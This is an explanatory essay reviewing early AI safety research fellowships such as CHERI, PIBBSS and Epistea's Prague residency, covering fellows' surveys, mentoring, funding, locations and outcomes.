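Nearly everyone found their mentor friendly. Ratings of mentors' usefulness fell into two groups, one high and one lower. L Rudolf L wasn't sure the groups were real, because the survey labelled the bottom of the scale "not very useful", which some fellows may have read as mild criticism and others as the worst possible mark.

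CHERI's mentors scored slightly lower than the others on both questions, and most of the fellows who gave their mentor full marks for both were at Stanford or Cambridge. But the scores varied a lot within CHERI, and with 21 fellows, two or three bad matches would be enough to produce a small difference, so the difference doesn't show that CHERI's smaller network was the cause. Newcomers may also need more help than a weekly conversation provides, and so find the same mentor less useful.

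The programmes differed much more clearly in where projects came from. Almost every Stanford fellow who answered said that less than half of the project idea was their own, while most Cambridge fellows said more than half was. This fits the application forms, since Stanford asked for no project, while Cambridge's long form asked applicants to develop their ideas, and Cambridge staff then looked for suitable mentors. A programme can apparently use its application form to decide how much of the research question fellows will choose themselves.

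Few fellows worked in teams, though many thought they would have got more done or enjoyed themselves more in one. Nobody who worked in a team would have preferred to work alone. L Rudolf L concluded that it was "very worthwhile" to have more team projects. The evidence is weak because people who dislike teams had probably avoided them, but letting willing fellows pair up takes an organiser very little effort. Two of the 19 Cambridge projects in Aldred's list were by pairs, both on biosecurity.

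### Was meeting for a week enough?

Fellows who worked entirely remotely made far fewer contacts than those who attended in person for all or part of the programme. On average, they would feel comfortable asking about four people in their cohort for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about ten for the other fellows. They expected to stay in touch with two others, compared with about five for the rest, and felt much less part of a community.

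Contacts matter more here than in an ordinary internship, because fellows named networking as one of the main benefits. At Cambridge the following year, many fellows also told ERA that social connections and collaboration with one another were among the most important parts of the programme.

The remote fellows were an unusual group, however. Almost everyone at Cambridge was there in person throughout, and almost everyone at CHERI for part of the time, so nearly all the fully remote fellows must have been in Stanford's programme. SERI (2022) had told international applicants that they could only join remotely, because it couldn't help them get visas. Someone in Europe may have fewer uses for contacts in California, and will find it harder to join a call at the end of the Californian working day. In Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, an assistant organiser of the Stanford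 fellowship says that it was difficult to run events across such different time zones, and that the organisers flew remote fellows to Berkeley for a three-day retreat.

In 2022, Stanford planned to bring everyone together for a week at the end of July. Remote fellows who came presumably described themselves in the survey as partly in person, so the fully remote group would be those who did not come. They may have been busier or less interested in the other fellows, and might have made fewer friends in any format. Stanford's respondents were split almost evenly between fully remote, partly in person and fully in person, so if its fellows answered the last questionnaire at the same rate as everyone else, only about seven respondents were fully remote.

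Even so, the gap between four contacts and ten is large, and AI Safety Camp's participants had also felt less able to ask people outside their own team for help as its online camps went on. It is reasonable to believe that fellows make fewer contacts when they work remotely, but the true difference may not be six.

Distance does not always have this effect. *A cyber-linked undergraduate research experience in computational biomolecular structure prediction and design* describes a US programme whose students formed a virtual cohort. At the end of the summer, their sense of community matched that of students in two in-person programmes. But they all worked in one narrow field, so they had more to talk about than a cohort in which some study neural networks and others nuclear deterrence.

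CHERI wanted to know whether spending only part of the summer together in person is enough, and the results were encouraging. Its fellows spent about a week and a half together, yet fellows who were partly in person reported about as many contacts, and as strong a sense of belonging, as those who shared an office all summer. The comparison may even have been a little unfair to CHERI, since it had chosen some newcomers, who presumably arrived knowing fewer people. It probably also helped that CHERI's fellows met in their first week and had the rest of the summer to build on that, while Stanford's remote fellows did not meet until their seventh.

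This result is less certain than the one about remote fellows. Most of the partly in-person fellows were at CHERI and most of the fully in-person fellows were at Cambridge, so it largely compares two programmes that differed in many other ways. Two groups of this size can also look alike by chance. However, fully in-person fellows enjoyed their summer more than partly in-person fellows. Cambridge's average enjoyment rating was about a point higher than that of the other two programmes, although free meals and a room in a Cambridge college may have contributed.

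Three CHERI fellows also said they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational problems, which would be up to a third of an eight-week programme at 40 hours a week. They seemed to have enjoyed the programme anyway, and may have misunderstood the question, which L Rudolf L admitted was badly phrased.

The survey found no difference between men and women in enjoyment, belonging or contacts. Women were 14 to 30% of the fellows who answered, depending on the programme, and were especially rare in technical AI safety. With so few women, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

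The three programmes soon became less alike. By 2025, SERI accepted only Stanford students. CHERI gave up its mixed format after one summer and held its 2023 fellowship in person in Geneva for the full eight weeks. PIBBSS, whose first fellowship was also in 2022, moved towards in-person work as well. For 2023, CHERI said it was especially keen on fellows interested in governance because of its close connections with policy organisations. The joint survey had covered only fellows' contacts within their own cohort, so it could not have shown how much fellows would gain from meeting people at those organisations.

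## From 2022: the PIBBSS fellowship and its summer in Prague

PIBBSS ran its first fellowship in the same summer as CHERI's second. While CHERI took students who might become researchers, PIBBSS took people who already did research in another subject, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, law or philosophy. Fellows had three months to work on a project with a mentor from AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The organisers were betting that brains, ecosystems and societies have enough in common with advanced AI for knowledge about them to apply to it.

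### Borrowing from other sciences

Alignment researchers had been borrowing ideas from other sciences for years, often from evolutionary biology. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet people want many other things and use contraception. Training an AI system for one goal may likewise produce a system that pursues another. Judging how far to trust such an analogy requires understanding both fields, but few alignment researchers have time to learn evolutionary biology properly, and most biologists have no reason to learn about alignment.

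One of the sample projects for 2022 was to use a pattern in ecology to explore whether plentiful computing power might favour many specialised AI services over a few general-purpose systems. Tropical rainforests have plenty of energy and very many species, and many of their organisms feed in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, but several of them are more flexible and intelligent about finding food. The first step would be to check whether this pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas.

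Even if the pattern is real, it may not apply to AI, because companies choose what to build, whereas rainforests develop without a plan. An ecologist might overlook this difference, and an alignment researcher might not know whether ecologists accept the pattern. PIBBSS tried to avoid useless analogies by having alignment researchers propose the projects, so that each one addressed a question that somebody in the field wanted answered.

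### The grant and the mentors

The LTFF granted $305,000 to Effective Altruism Switzerland for the first fellowship (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). This was about nine times what the fund had given earlier that year for CHERI's first ten places, and roughly a seventh of its total payout that round. PIBBSS was presumably too new to receive the money itself. Effective Altruism Switzerland also ran CHERI. PIBBSS named CHERI as a partner in its first call for applications, along with Stanford's initiative and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. A year later, PIBBSS (2023) named only the Prague centre.

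Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated the application for the fund, wrote that the main reason for the grant was the strong group of mentors keen to take part. His main worry was that many fellows would have little background in AI safety or effective altruism and might not continue doing good safety work after the summer. The fund went ahead because it thought the field badly needed such people, and because the fellowship would at least show how many of them stayed.

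CHERI was still looking for advisors when the fund assessed its first programme, whereas PIBBSS had attracted mentors before its call for applications closed. It could offer them collaborators who knew things they didn't, which a programme for undergraduates usually couldn't. In a survey after the first summer, mentors said the main benefits for them were developing their own thinking, meeting possible collaborators and making progress on research with their fellow. Their enthusiasm is evidence that the projects were interesting, but it has little bearing on whether a neuroscientist will still be working on AI safety two years later.

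Stipends probably took up more than half of the grant. PIBBSS paid $3,000 a month, so 20 fellows for three months would have cost about $180,000, or 59% of the $305,000. That would have left $125,000 for two retreats, travel, accommodation, the office and the organisers' pay. This split is rough, because PIBBSS may have had other funding. Its fellows earned about $690 a week, slightly less than the students at CHERI and Stanford that summer, although most of the fellows were more experienced. The fellows could also claim travel and accommodation costs.

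### The first summer

The 2022 fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The others were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers had hoped for more people from law, politics and the theoretical social sciences, and considered the shortfall a missed opportunity.

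Many fellows knew little about AI risk, so PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group for them beforehand. The summer opened with a retreat outside Oxford, with lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and sessions on recognising where an analogy breaks down. A few weeks before the end, the fellows presented their work and asked for criticism at a second retreat, held near Prague alongside a summer school on AI alignment.

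For the rest of the summer, the fellows could work wherever they liked, visit their mentor at PIBBSS's expense or use a shared office in Prague. When PIBBSS advertised the next edition, it listed "shared office space for the cohort" among the features of the first, but going to Prague had been optional. The fellows had a weekly check-in and a talk by an outside speaker about every two weeks. Some got more individual help from the organisers than others.

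PIBBSS's organisers, who had applied for money to run the fellowship again, judged the results themselves. They thought 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed the summer had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some fellows changed their research direction or took new jobs. The organisers had seen nothing to confirm Hubinger's worry but said it was largely too early to tell.

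Ten of the 14 mentors answered the survey. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. Those eight would still be a majority of the mentors even if all four who didn't answer regretted taking part. This is probably the best evidence from the first summer, because busy researchers have less reason than the organisers to flatter the programme. However, people who agree to mentor are likely to be those who expect to enjoy it.

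### Little to read, and trouble with machine learning

The organisers said their biggest disappointment was that fellows had written up too little of their work by the end of the summer. They suspected this was partly because fellows followed academic habit and aimed for papers, when a forum post would have let other alignment researchers see and criticise the idea months earlier.

The fellows may not have been wrong. A postdoctoral researcher in biology needs papers to get the next job, and a forum post counts for very little in a biology department. A journal would also have sent the work to reviewers unconnected with PIBBSS. But a paper that comes out a year later doesn't help anyone judge the programme now.

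A reader asked why the organisers' review didn't link to the projects it praised. An organiser replied that much of the work was unpublished. Some teams were still working, some had submitted to academic venues, some worried that their results could be misused, and some projects were meant only to inform the mentor's research. PIBBSS offered to show evaluators a more detailed report under certain conditions. These reasons are reasonable, but outsiders still could not check the figure of 6 to 10 fellows.

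The weakest results came in prosaic alignment, which is work on the safety of systems built with current machine-learning methods. About five fellows tried to apply ideas from cognitive science, evolutionary biology or statistical physics to it. The projects that went well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. Five projects are too few to prove much, but that knowledge plausibly helped, since a biologist who doesn't know how a neural network learns can't tell which parts of evolution resemble it.

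Fellows did better on more abstract subjects, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or how order emerges in complex systems. The organisers estimated that roughly half of these projects gained momentum. The fellows' own disciplines ask similar questions and use similar terms, so they had less to translate. The benefits of this work are the hardest to show because, as the organisers acknowledged, it would make AI safer only indirectly, for example by helping researchers to predict how future systems will behave.

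The organisers planned to teach more machine learning and, for projects that required it, to prefer applicants who already knew some. Choosing such applicants is easier, but it slightly undercuts the idea behind the fellowship, because PIBBSS may be the only AI safety programme open to a physicist who doesn't already train neural networks. One who does could probably get into others.

### Six weeks together in 2023

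The second fellowship ran from mid-June to mid-September 2023. Most of its changes responded to a complaint from 2022, when fellows with little research experience had struggled and needed more structure than the programme gave them. The organisers decided to accept fewer people without graduate-level experience. According to PIBBSS (2024), fellows in 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than those in 2022, and the typical fellow was finishing or had recently finished a doctorate.

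To get more written work, the organisers asked every fellow for three reports, at the start, middle and end of the summer. In each, fellows set out their goal, their plan and how the work might reduce the risk from AI. They also wrote a "pre-mortem", imagining that the project had failed and explaining why. Fellows therefore had to write down their ideas while they could still change their plans, and the organisers could comment on what they wrote.

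The fellowship ended with a symposium that had about 170 visitors. Fellows now had a deadline for having something to present, and people outside the programme could hear about the work without waiting for a journal. PIBBSS also put talks online. Its list of the 2023 projects marks only one of the 18 fellows as having submitted no written work. The organisers published no such list for 2022, so the exact change is unknown.

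The other big change was that the whole cohort spent time together. Fellows worked remotely for six weeks, then spent six weeks in Prague at Fixed Point, Epistea's coworking house, with free accommodation. The organisers thought this contributed significantly to the fellows' research, motivation and understanding of AI risk. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages there. A mentor who visited for a week would have liked to stay longer.

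CHERI's 2022 fellows spent most of their shared time at the start of the summer. PIBBSS put it in the second half, but its fellows had already met at an opening retreat before the remote weeks. Fellows who share an office later in the summer have results to discuss by then, but someone who has spent six weeks on a bad idea hears about it from colleagues rather late. Money and other commitments may have mattered more, since six weeks away from home is easier to arrange than 12, especially for someone with a university job.

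All this took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, split between Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, and Dušan Nešić, with some outside help on tasks such as reading applications.

### Fellows without a mentor

PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows in 2023, compared with 14 mentors for 20 fellows in 2022. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two, so between two and five fellows probably had no mentor.

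The organisers had been considering this since the first summer. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and advising fellows takes time away from their own work. If each fellow needs a mentor, the number of willing mentors limits the size of the programme, however much money it has. After 2022 the organisers suggested replacing some of the mentors' time with help from staff, feedback from other fellows, or a partnership with a junior AI researcher. They also warned that a programme with less mentoring would be hard to run well.

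In 2023 the organisers let a fellow work without a mentor only if they were excited about the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work independently. These fellows still had the reading groups, the three reports and occasional meetings with the organisers, and they shared a building with colleagues for six weeks. The organisers concluded that the arrangement had essentially worked well and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

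This is encouraging, but the organisers had picked these few people because they expected them to cope, so the other fellows might not have managed without a mentor. A neuroscientist can be capable of independent research and still not know which questions matter for AI safety, or that someone tried the same analogy five years ago and gave up. The mentor was there to catch such mistakes. Staff who know the field can catch some of them, but probably not in every subject from decision theory to tort law.

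Choosing more experienced fellows may help more than removing mentors. One mentor in 2023 reported that a project had gone about as well as it could have with very little guidance. Another said they spent most of their meetings hearing what the fellow had found that week and encouraging them to continue. PIBBSS chose which comments to publish, so these were probably among its best cases. Still, a mentor with meetings like that could take on a second fellow more easily than one teaching an undergraduate how to frame a question. Programmes that accept beginners, as CHERI did, presumably need more mentoring for each place they offer.

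### Why 2023 went better

The organisers were much more excited about the research from 2023 than from 2022, and believed more fellows had moved into AI safety because of the programme. They gave much of the credit for the research to the three reports and their own closer attention to output.

They may be right, but they had changed nearly everything in the same year. People with three more years of experience would probably have produced more and better work even in the 2022 programme. The fellows also shared an office and had a symposium to prepare for, and the organisers had a year of practice. PIBBSS had become better known, and far more people were interested in AI by the summer of 2023 than when the first call went out, so the applicants may have been stronger or more committed before they arrived.

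Comparing the two halves of the 2023 summer doesn't separate these causes either. Fellows may have been most productive in Prague because they were together, or because people write most in the last six weeks before a deadline. The fellow with the 70-page paper had reached the writing stage by then and might have finished it at home.

The two evaluations are also hard to compare. For 2022 the organisers estimated how many fellows had made progress and reported how mentors had answered a question about their time. For 2023 they published no equivalent figures, only their own impressions and a selection of comments from fellows and mentors. If they had asked outside researchers to rate the work of both cohorts, they could have measured how much better the second was. To find out why, they could have started by comparing the less experienced fellows of 2023 with fellows of similar experience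 in 2022. With 38 people across the two years, though, even that might have been inconclusive.

After two summers, Ammann was not entirely happy with the research. She thought theories about intelligence too often stayed abstract because nobody tested them on real systems, and she came to favour having perhaps 10 to 15% of each cohort do experimental work in machine learning.

### Whether the fellows stayed

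The organisers wrote that they were pleasantly surprised by how committed the 2023 fellows remained to working on AI risk. Some published relevant research, taught university courses on AI safety or joined organisations in the field, and an assistant professor of law began working on AI liability. Hubinger had feared the opposite, but the organisers didn't say how many of the 18 fellows were still working on AI risk.

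In January 2024 PIBBSS also began to host its own full-time researchers, called affiliates. According to PIBBSS, it had five on six-month terms when it advertised the 2024 fellowship, and some former fellows became affiliates. The role gives promising fellows somewhere to go when the summer ends. However, a post at PIBBSS is weaker evidence of the fellowship's success than a job elsewhere, because PIBBSS both trained the fellow and pays them.

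Ryan Kidd of MATS, another research programme for people entering AI safety, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained the decision in *Why I Funded PIBBSS*. Kidd thought PIBBSS had a decent record of finding experienced academics outside computer science and helping them apply their skills to AI safety. Kidd was especially interested in what MATS calls "connectors", people who link speculative theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Connectors are hard to find, and few employers have jobs for them. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, which was too short to train them. Kidd put the ideal length at 12 to 24 months.

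By that standard, the PIBBSS fellowship is also much too short. Kidd's argument works better for the affiliate posts, or for a fellowship that leads to one, than for a three-month fellowship alone. Kidd, who had found selection very difficult at MATS, also wanted PIBBSS to publish how it chose among its applicants.

PIBBSS has published the names of the 50 fellows in its first three cohorts, so somebody could look up what they do now and report what share still work on AI safety. That would do much to answer the question that partly motivated the LTFF's grant.

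### From Prague to London and Cape Town

PIBBSS left Prague after one summer. The 2024 fellowship ran from June to September at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, where its 12 fellows could work for the full three months. PIBBSS's organisers said they moved for practical advantages and more contact with the wider AI safety community. The only practical advantage they described was that fellows got meals and snacks at the office. They did not complain about Prague or Fixed Point.

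The case for more contact is plausible. Clem von Stengel, whom PIBBSS had hired to direct the fellowship, used the location to organise fairly regular extra events for the fellows, which some of them valued highly. But one comment the organisers quoted in London's favour compares LISA with working from home or in an office that has nothing to do with alignment, not with Fixed Point, where the previous cohort had worked alongside one another on AI safety.

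Feedback from fellows and mentors suggested that the 2024 cohort also needed better cohesion, which a longer stay together should have improved. Part of the reason may be that PIBBSS cut the closing retreat to save money, a decision it later regretted. Another may be that 12 people in a large shared office spend more of their time with everyone else there, and so get to know one another less well than 18 people in a house in Prague. If so, some of the weaker cohesion came from the wider contacts that PIBBSS had moved to London to get.

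Most mentors were still satisfied. Six of the eight who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again. The organisers thought that the fellows were more senior than in 2023 and that their work was closer to publication.

The research was also moving towards ordinary machine learning. Judging by PIBBSS's descriptions, about a third of the 2023 fellows and more than half of the 2024 fellows studied language models or neural network training. This was a sensible response to the trouble of the first summer, but Kidd had warned that PIBBSS might drift towards mainstream work and lose its value as a place for "weird ideas". The organisers seem to have partly shared this concern, since they planned to restore a better balance of subjects in 2025.

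For 2025, PIBBSS offered fellows $3,000 a month, the same as in 2022, plus $1,000 for housing if they had to relocate. It listed the location as Berkeley or London, to be confirmed, and did not state its choice in its calls for 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded up to six places for research on cooperation between AI systems.

By January 2026 the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship kept the name PIBBSS. The summer 2026 cohort met in London. PIBBSS then added a winter edition for about 20 fellows in Cape Town, its first in the southern hemisphere.

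| Edition | Where the fellows worked | Fellows | Organisation's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Anywhere, with retreats near Oxford and Prague and an optional office in Prague | 20 | PIBBSS |
| Summer 2023 | Remotely for six weeks, then in Prague for six | 18 | PIBBSS |
| Summer 2024 | London | 12 | PIBBSS |
| Summer 2025 | Berkeley or London | – | PIBBSS |
| Summer 2026 | London | – | PrincInt |
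| November 2026–February 2027 | Cape Town | About 20 | PrincInt |

No cohort since 2023 has been based in continental Europe, and the organisation's other work has shifted towards North America. At the start of 2026, PrincInt was recruiting mathematicians for two-year posts in Toronto, and it wanted its new events organiser to live in the United States or Canada.

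## 2022 to 2023: the Prague Fall Season and the Epistea Residency

The house where PIBBSS hosted its fellows for six weeks in 2023 had opened about a year earlier for another purpose. From September to December 2022, Epistea ran the Prague Fall Season, which tried to bring as many people as possible from effective altruism and the rationality community to Prague at the same time. The main part of the season was a residency. The rationality community is a loose network of people who want to reason better and avoid predictable mistakes, and it formed around blogs and forums. Many of its members worry about AI, but much of what they study isn't directly related to it.

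### A weekend turned into three months

The season grew out of EAGxPrague, an effective altruism conference in May 2022. The organisers liked the mood there and regretted that everyone was in town for only a weekend, so they decided to invite people back for 12 weeks.

Prague Fall Season (2022), the project's website, explains why the organisers wanted a season. People hold smaller events around the big conferences in London and San Francisco, and sometimes start working together. But this activity lasts only a few days, nobody tells visitors beforehand that a longer stay would be worthwhile, and those who do stay get little help. In a season, the organisers announce the dates in advance and provide desks.

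The dates matter because how much each person gains from coming depends on who else comes. A researcher in Lisbon may gain a lot from spending October in Prague if 50 people with similar interests are there too, but would gain little from going alone. The organisers described the autumn's events as a Schelling point, the game theory term for a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it. They hoped other places would hold seasons at other times of year, perhaps the Bay Area in winter. People could then live wherever they liked and still spend part of the year around many others with similar interests, possibly taking fewer flights than if they went to every conference.

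This is a good argument for agreeing on a time and place, but a weaker one for three months. Epistea's first project gives some reason to doubt that people need that long to get to know one another.

### Epistea before the season

Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to study and teach rationality. That summer they ran the Epistea Summer Experiment, a six-day workshop in Prague on how groups think and act together. They thought the rationality community had concentrated on teaching individuals to think clearly and had few tested methods for groups. They were interested in the difficulty that arises because people use shared beliefs to coordinate as well as to track the truth. For example, a team may work well partly because everyone professes confidence in the plan, and a member who insists on expressing honest doubt can make coordination harder.

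The workshop borrowed from a Czech tradition of experiential education, in which people learn by going through a situation and then discussing it. In one game, participants used up a shared resource. In another, teams solved problems while one or two of their members were secretly saboteurs. Half the participants rated two of the games about coordination "extremely useful". The organisers admitted to preparing some activities at the last minute, overestimating people's stamina and creating a "logistical nightmare" by holding the workshop back to back with a summer school on AI.

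After the workshop, participants said they would feel comfortable asking about eight more people for help with a rationality-related task than before. That is close to the ten or so contacts that in-person fellows reported after the 2022 existential-risk fellowships. The survey questions differed, and people tend to give favorable answers on the last day of an intense week. Still, it seems that a few days together can produce most of the acquaintances that a longer stay does. If so, the case for a longer stay depends on what people later do together, such as starting a project, which is harder to count.

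Epistea planned more workshops for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them and most of the original staff moved on. Two years later Irena Kotíková, who was organising the season, needed a fiscal sponsor for her upcoming projects. According to Epistea, she and Kulveit decided to revive the organisation under her leadership as an umbrella for many projects, both its own and other people's. It became a service organisation that supplied offices, staff and legal status, and it did much less of the research and teaching Kulveit had set it up to do.

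### The first residency

For up to three months between September and November 2022, Epistea offered residents a stipend, travel and accommodation costs, a desk, and a retreat near Prague. It wanted people who were working remotely and wanted a change, starting something new, or facing a big decision. Residents chose their own projects and did not need a mentor or a finished product.

The residency was much looser than any of the fellowships running that year. A CHERI fellow with no progress by August would have had to explain this to a mentor, but a resident in Prague could spend October deciding to abandon a project. Epistea might reasonably have counted that as a success, since it had invited people facing large decisions. However, almost any outcome fits an aim this loose, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

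Epistea reported 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors. According to one account of a talk Kotíková gave in Berlin in 2023, there were 27 residents, who stayed just over nine weeks on average. The counts may differ because of who was considered long-term. If the second figures are right, about 20 residents were in Prague at any one time during the 12 weeks. The organisers had hoped to bring in 30 to 60 people for longer stays, so they needed other long-term visitors to reach even 30. They may have had them, since up to 60 people apparently used the house on the busiest days, though some were locals and staff.

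Besides AI safety, residents worked on animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness, and community building, and some were still exploring. The season's biggest events were four workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions. The workshops had 137 participants in all, and each lasted four and a half days in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. If Epistea counted these participants among its 300 visitors, a large share of the 300 may have spent little time in the city. Their experience would have been much like attending a conference, the format the season was supposed to improve on.

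The organisers prepared at a reckless pace, and knew it. They decided in May to start in September, and had to launch the season, the revived organisation and a new office at the same time. Kotíková thought afterwards that something was always being neglected, but that the alternative was to wait a year and a half. She regretted not settling reimbursements and house rules beforehand. Newcomers to a permanent community can pick up its habits, but 60 people from different countries who have just met do not know who cleans the kitchen or whom to tell about a bad experience. The organisers thought they had been lucky to avoid serious trouble.

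Residents also wanted clearer guidance on what Epistea expected of them. PIBBSS heard a similar complaint from its less experienced fellows that year, and both organisations responded by requiring more written or finished work in 2023.

The published evidence that the season helped anyone's work is thin. Epistea counted residents, visitors and events but gave no figure for collaborations, which were the season's purpose. One participant wrote that Fixed Point was by far the best office they had ever worked in, and praised the coffee, the cheesecake and the large park nearby, which was good for walking conversations. A pleasant office probably helps people work. But someone who already had a remote job and a project would have continued with both at home, so the season's effect on them was what they did differently because of the people they met.

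### Would Prague just take people from other hubs?

A reader of the 2022 announcement welcomed the project but worried about the number of similar ones. The reader had recently heard of projects to build hubs, or cities with many effective altruists, in Boston, Cape Town, the Bahamas and Berlin. The worry was that donors would gain nothing by paying one city to attract people from a second and paying the second to attract them back. The reader compared this with American states outbidding one another for companies. They suspected that in practice smaller hubs mostly attract people who live nearby or have no hub, and suggested giving those people priority for residencies.

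Someone who knew the Prague community well replied that the project was mainly about the season, not about establishing a hub, and that Prague already had one. The community had had a coworking space since about 2017, earlier than almost anywhere else, and about 15 people working full time on relevant projects. Its members had spent more time on their work than on telling others about it. The same person also defended having several hubs, arguing that a single giant one would be vulnerable to physical catastrophe and, more importantly, to social pressure. If one side in America's culture wars turned against effective altruism, for instance, a movement concentrated in the United States would suffer both from the hostility and from its own reaction to it.

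The claim that Prague had a community is credible. *SSC Meetups Everywhere*, a list of gatherings for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, includes one at Epistea, a "rationalist coworking space" in Prague, on Wednesday 25 September, a date that fits 2019. Prague's rank among European cities is less certain. According to the season's website, the city was comparable to or larger than probably any other hub on the continent, with about 20 people working full time in relevant organisations. Another reader had counted more than 30 such people in Berlin, though the two counts may have used different definitions.

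A season is temporary, which answers the worry about money better than an existing community does. A donor can waste as much by luring people to an old hub as to a new one, but someone who comes from Oxford for ten weeks then goes home, perhaps with new collaborators. Another reader, who led a small group far from any hub, had applied for this kind of visit. They wanted to spend some time among people who shared their interests but did not want to move to Prague.

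Robustness is a good reason for having several hubs, but it applies more to permanent residents than to visitors who leave in December. It also depends on the hubs being independent, and hubs in different countries can still rely on the same few donors, in which case a financial shock affects them all. FTX collapsed while the first Prague season was still under way. Its foundation had apparently been one of the possible funding sources that encouraged the organisers to plan ambitiously.

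Epistea could have found out whether Prague drew people from other hubs by asking residents where they lived and what they would otherwise have done that autumn. With fewer than 30 residents, this would have taken an afternoon. The reader's worry would have had some force, even for a nine-week stay, if most residents came from London or Berkeley. But if most had no such community at home, donors were paying for something those residents could not easily get elsewhere.

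### Teams, deadlines and a narrower subject

For 2023, Epistea kept the season but redesigned the residency for teams working towards a specific result. It was scheduled to run for ten weeks, from 18 September to 25 November. In May Epistea was looking for six to ten teams of three to five people (18 to 50 in total), but by the summer it had settled on 20 to 30 people. Applicants without a team could apply too, and the organisers would suggest others they could team up with. A few people could work alone if their project required it.

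| | 2022 residency | 2023 residency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to three months | Ten weeks |
| Who applied | Individuals | Mainly teams of three to five |
| Subject | Open | Rationality and epistemics |
| Mentors | Not required | Promised for each team |
| Result | None required | An output or a milestone |
| Pay and travel | Offered to residents | Only if Epistea or the teams could raise the money |
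| Numbers | 25 to 27 | About 30 expected |

The subject also became narrower. Epistea (2023) wrote in its call for applications that the residency was about epistemics and applied rationality "rather than AI alignment directly", though a project could advance both. It thought research on rationality had slowed and become more neglected, although clear thinking mattered at least as much as before. People in the rationality community had turned to working on AI risk itself, but in Epistea's view many of the dangers in a transition to powerful AI would depend on whether people, especially groups, could think clearly about it.

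This argument has some merit. A government that has to decide within weeks whether to halt a dangerous project needs officials who can disagree productively, and better alignment research would not supply them. But the same argument justifies a very wide range of work, because clearer thinking would help with nearly everything. The residency would contribute to AI safety only if its methods worked, the people making decisions about AI adopted them, and those people then made better decisions. Ten weeks is enough to make some progress on the first condition.

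Some of the projects Epistea suggested were closer to AI than others. One was an automated aid for "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change either person's mind if that person turned out to be wrong about it. A language model could perhaps propose such claims or detect when the two were misunderstanding each other. Epistea also suggested ways to help the public understand the transition to AI, and metaphors to counter biases in the debate about AI risk. Other projects, such as a theory of rational choice or a new way to teach habits, did not need to involve AI. A team could meet every requirement without working on AI safety, so it would be a mistake to count all of the 2023 residents as AI safety researchers.

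In May, Epistea advertised for mentors and invited interest from prospective residents. The mentors would help choose the research questions and guide the teams. By July, Epistea had a tentative list of seven: Anna Salamon, Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann, Eli Tyre, Gavin Leech, Raymond Douglas and Damon Sasi. At least two of them already had ties to Epistea, since Kulveit had founded it and Ammann was running PIBBSS, which it supported. This suggests that even with an open call, a small organisation finds much of its help among people it knows.

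Working in teams made the shortage of mentors easier to manage. There were seven mentors for 30 residents, a much lower ratio than PIBBSS's 11 for 18 fellows that summer, but with six to ten teams, there was roughly one mentor per team. Team members can also catch one another's mistakes between meetings. However, they lose individual attention, and a resident who joined a team at the organisers' suggestion might spend ten weeks on somebody else's idea.

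### Who would pay for it

When Epistea announced the 2023 residency in May, it didn't have the money for it. By July CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to cover part of the programme, but teams had to apply to CFAR separately to fund their own projects. Epistea told people who could only come with funding to apply anyway and promised more information by late July. Successful applicants would hear by early August and start on 18 September, leaving about six weeks to rearrange their jobs and find somewhere to live. Anyone with a lease, a child or a strict employer would have found this difficult, particularly without knowing whether there would be a stipend.

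The house was expensive too. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) describes five floors in the Vinohrady district, with desks for up to 50 people, an event room for 60, two kitchens, a garden, a small gym and up to ten guest beds. The space's name refers to fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that certain functions leave at least one point unchanged and appear in many of the subjects its users studied.

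A subsidy had covered the early costs, but by May 2023 Epistea was moving to paid membership. A desk cost €880 a month, including lunch and snacks, a price based on the house's monthly running costs. That would have taken nearly a third of PIBBSS's $3,000 monthly stipend. Epistea offered discounts to students and people with unstable incomes, and was looking for a long-term donor to fund the discounts. Even with every desk taken at full price, membership would have brought in only €44,000 a month.

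A season makes this problem harder because the organisers must keep the building all year but fill it only in autumn. PIBBSS's fellows helped fill it in the summer of 2023, and Epistea was also looking for conferences, hackathons and permanent tenants. A smaller office, with extra space rented for the busy months, might have been cheaper, but it would have lacked the large common rooms where people from different projects were supposed to meet.

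Epistea also expected visitors to the 2023 season to pay at least part of their costs, with financial help in some cases, whereas in 2022 it had been able to offer more support. Asking visitors to contribute was a sensible way to keep the house open, but it favoured people whose employers would pay. People without a hub, whom the reader in 2022 had wanted Epistea to put first, less often have such employers.

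Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $229,000 in general support for Epistea, including a first tranche of $40,000. Jaan Tallinn gave the money through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose decisions the fund included in its announcement. The fund gave Epistea nothing in its own round, but the amounts Lightspeed had already awarded influenced the fund's decisions. The announcement does not show how much of the $229,000 went to the residency, the house or other work.

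That announcement also included money for two organisations Epistea sponsored, with $186,000 for PIBBSS and $243,500 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a Prague group working on AI alignment. Although the total of $658,500 was enough to make Epistea look secure, only about a third of it was for Epistea itself.

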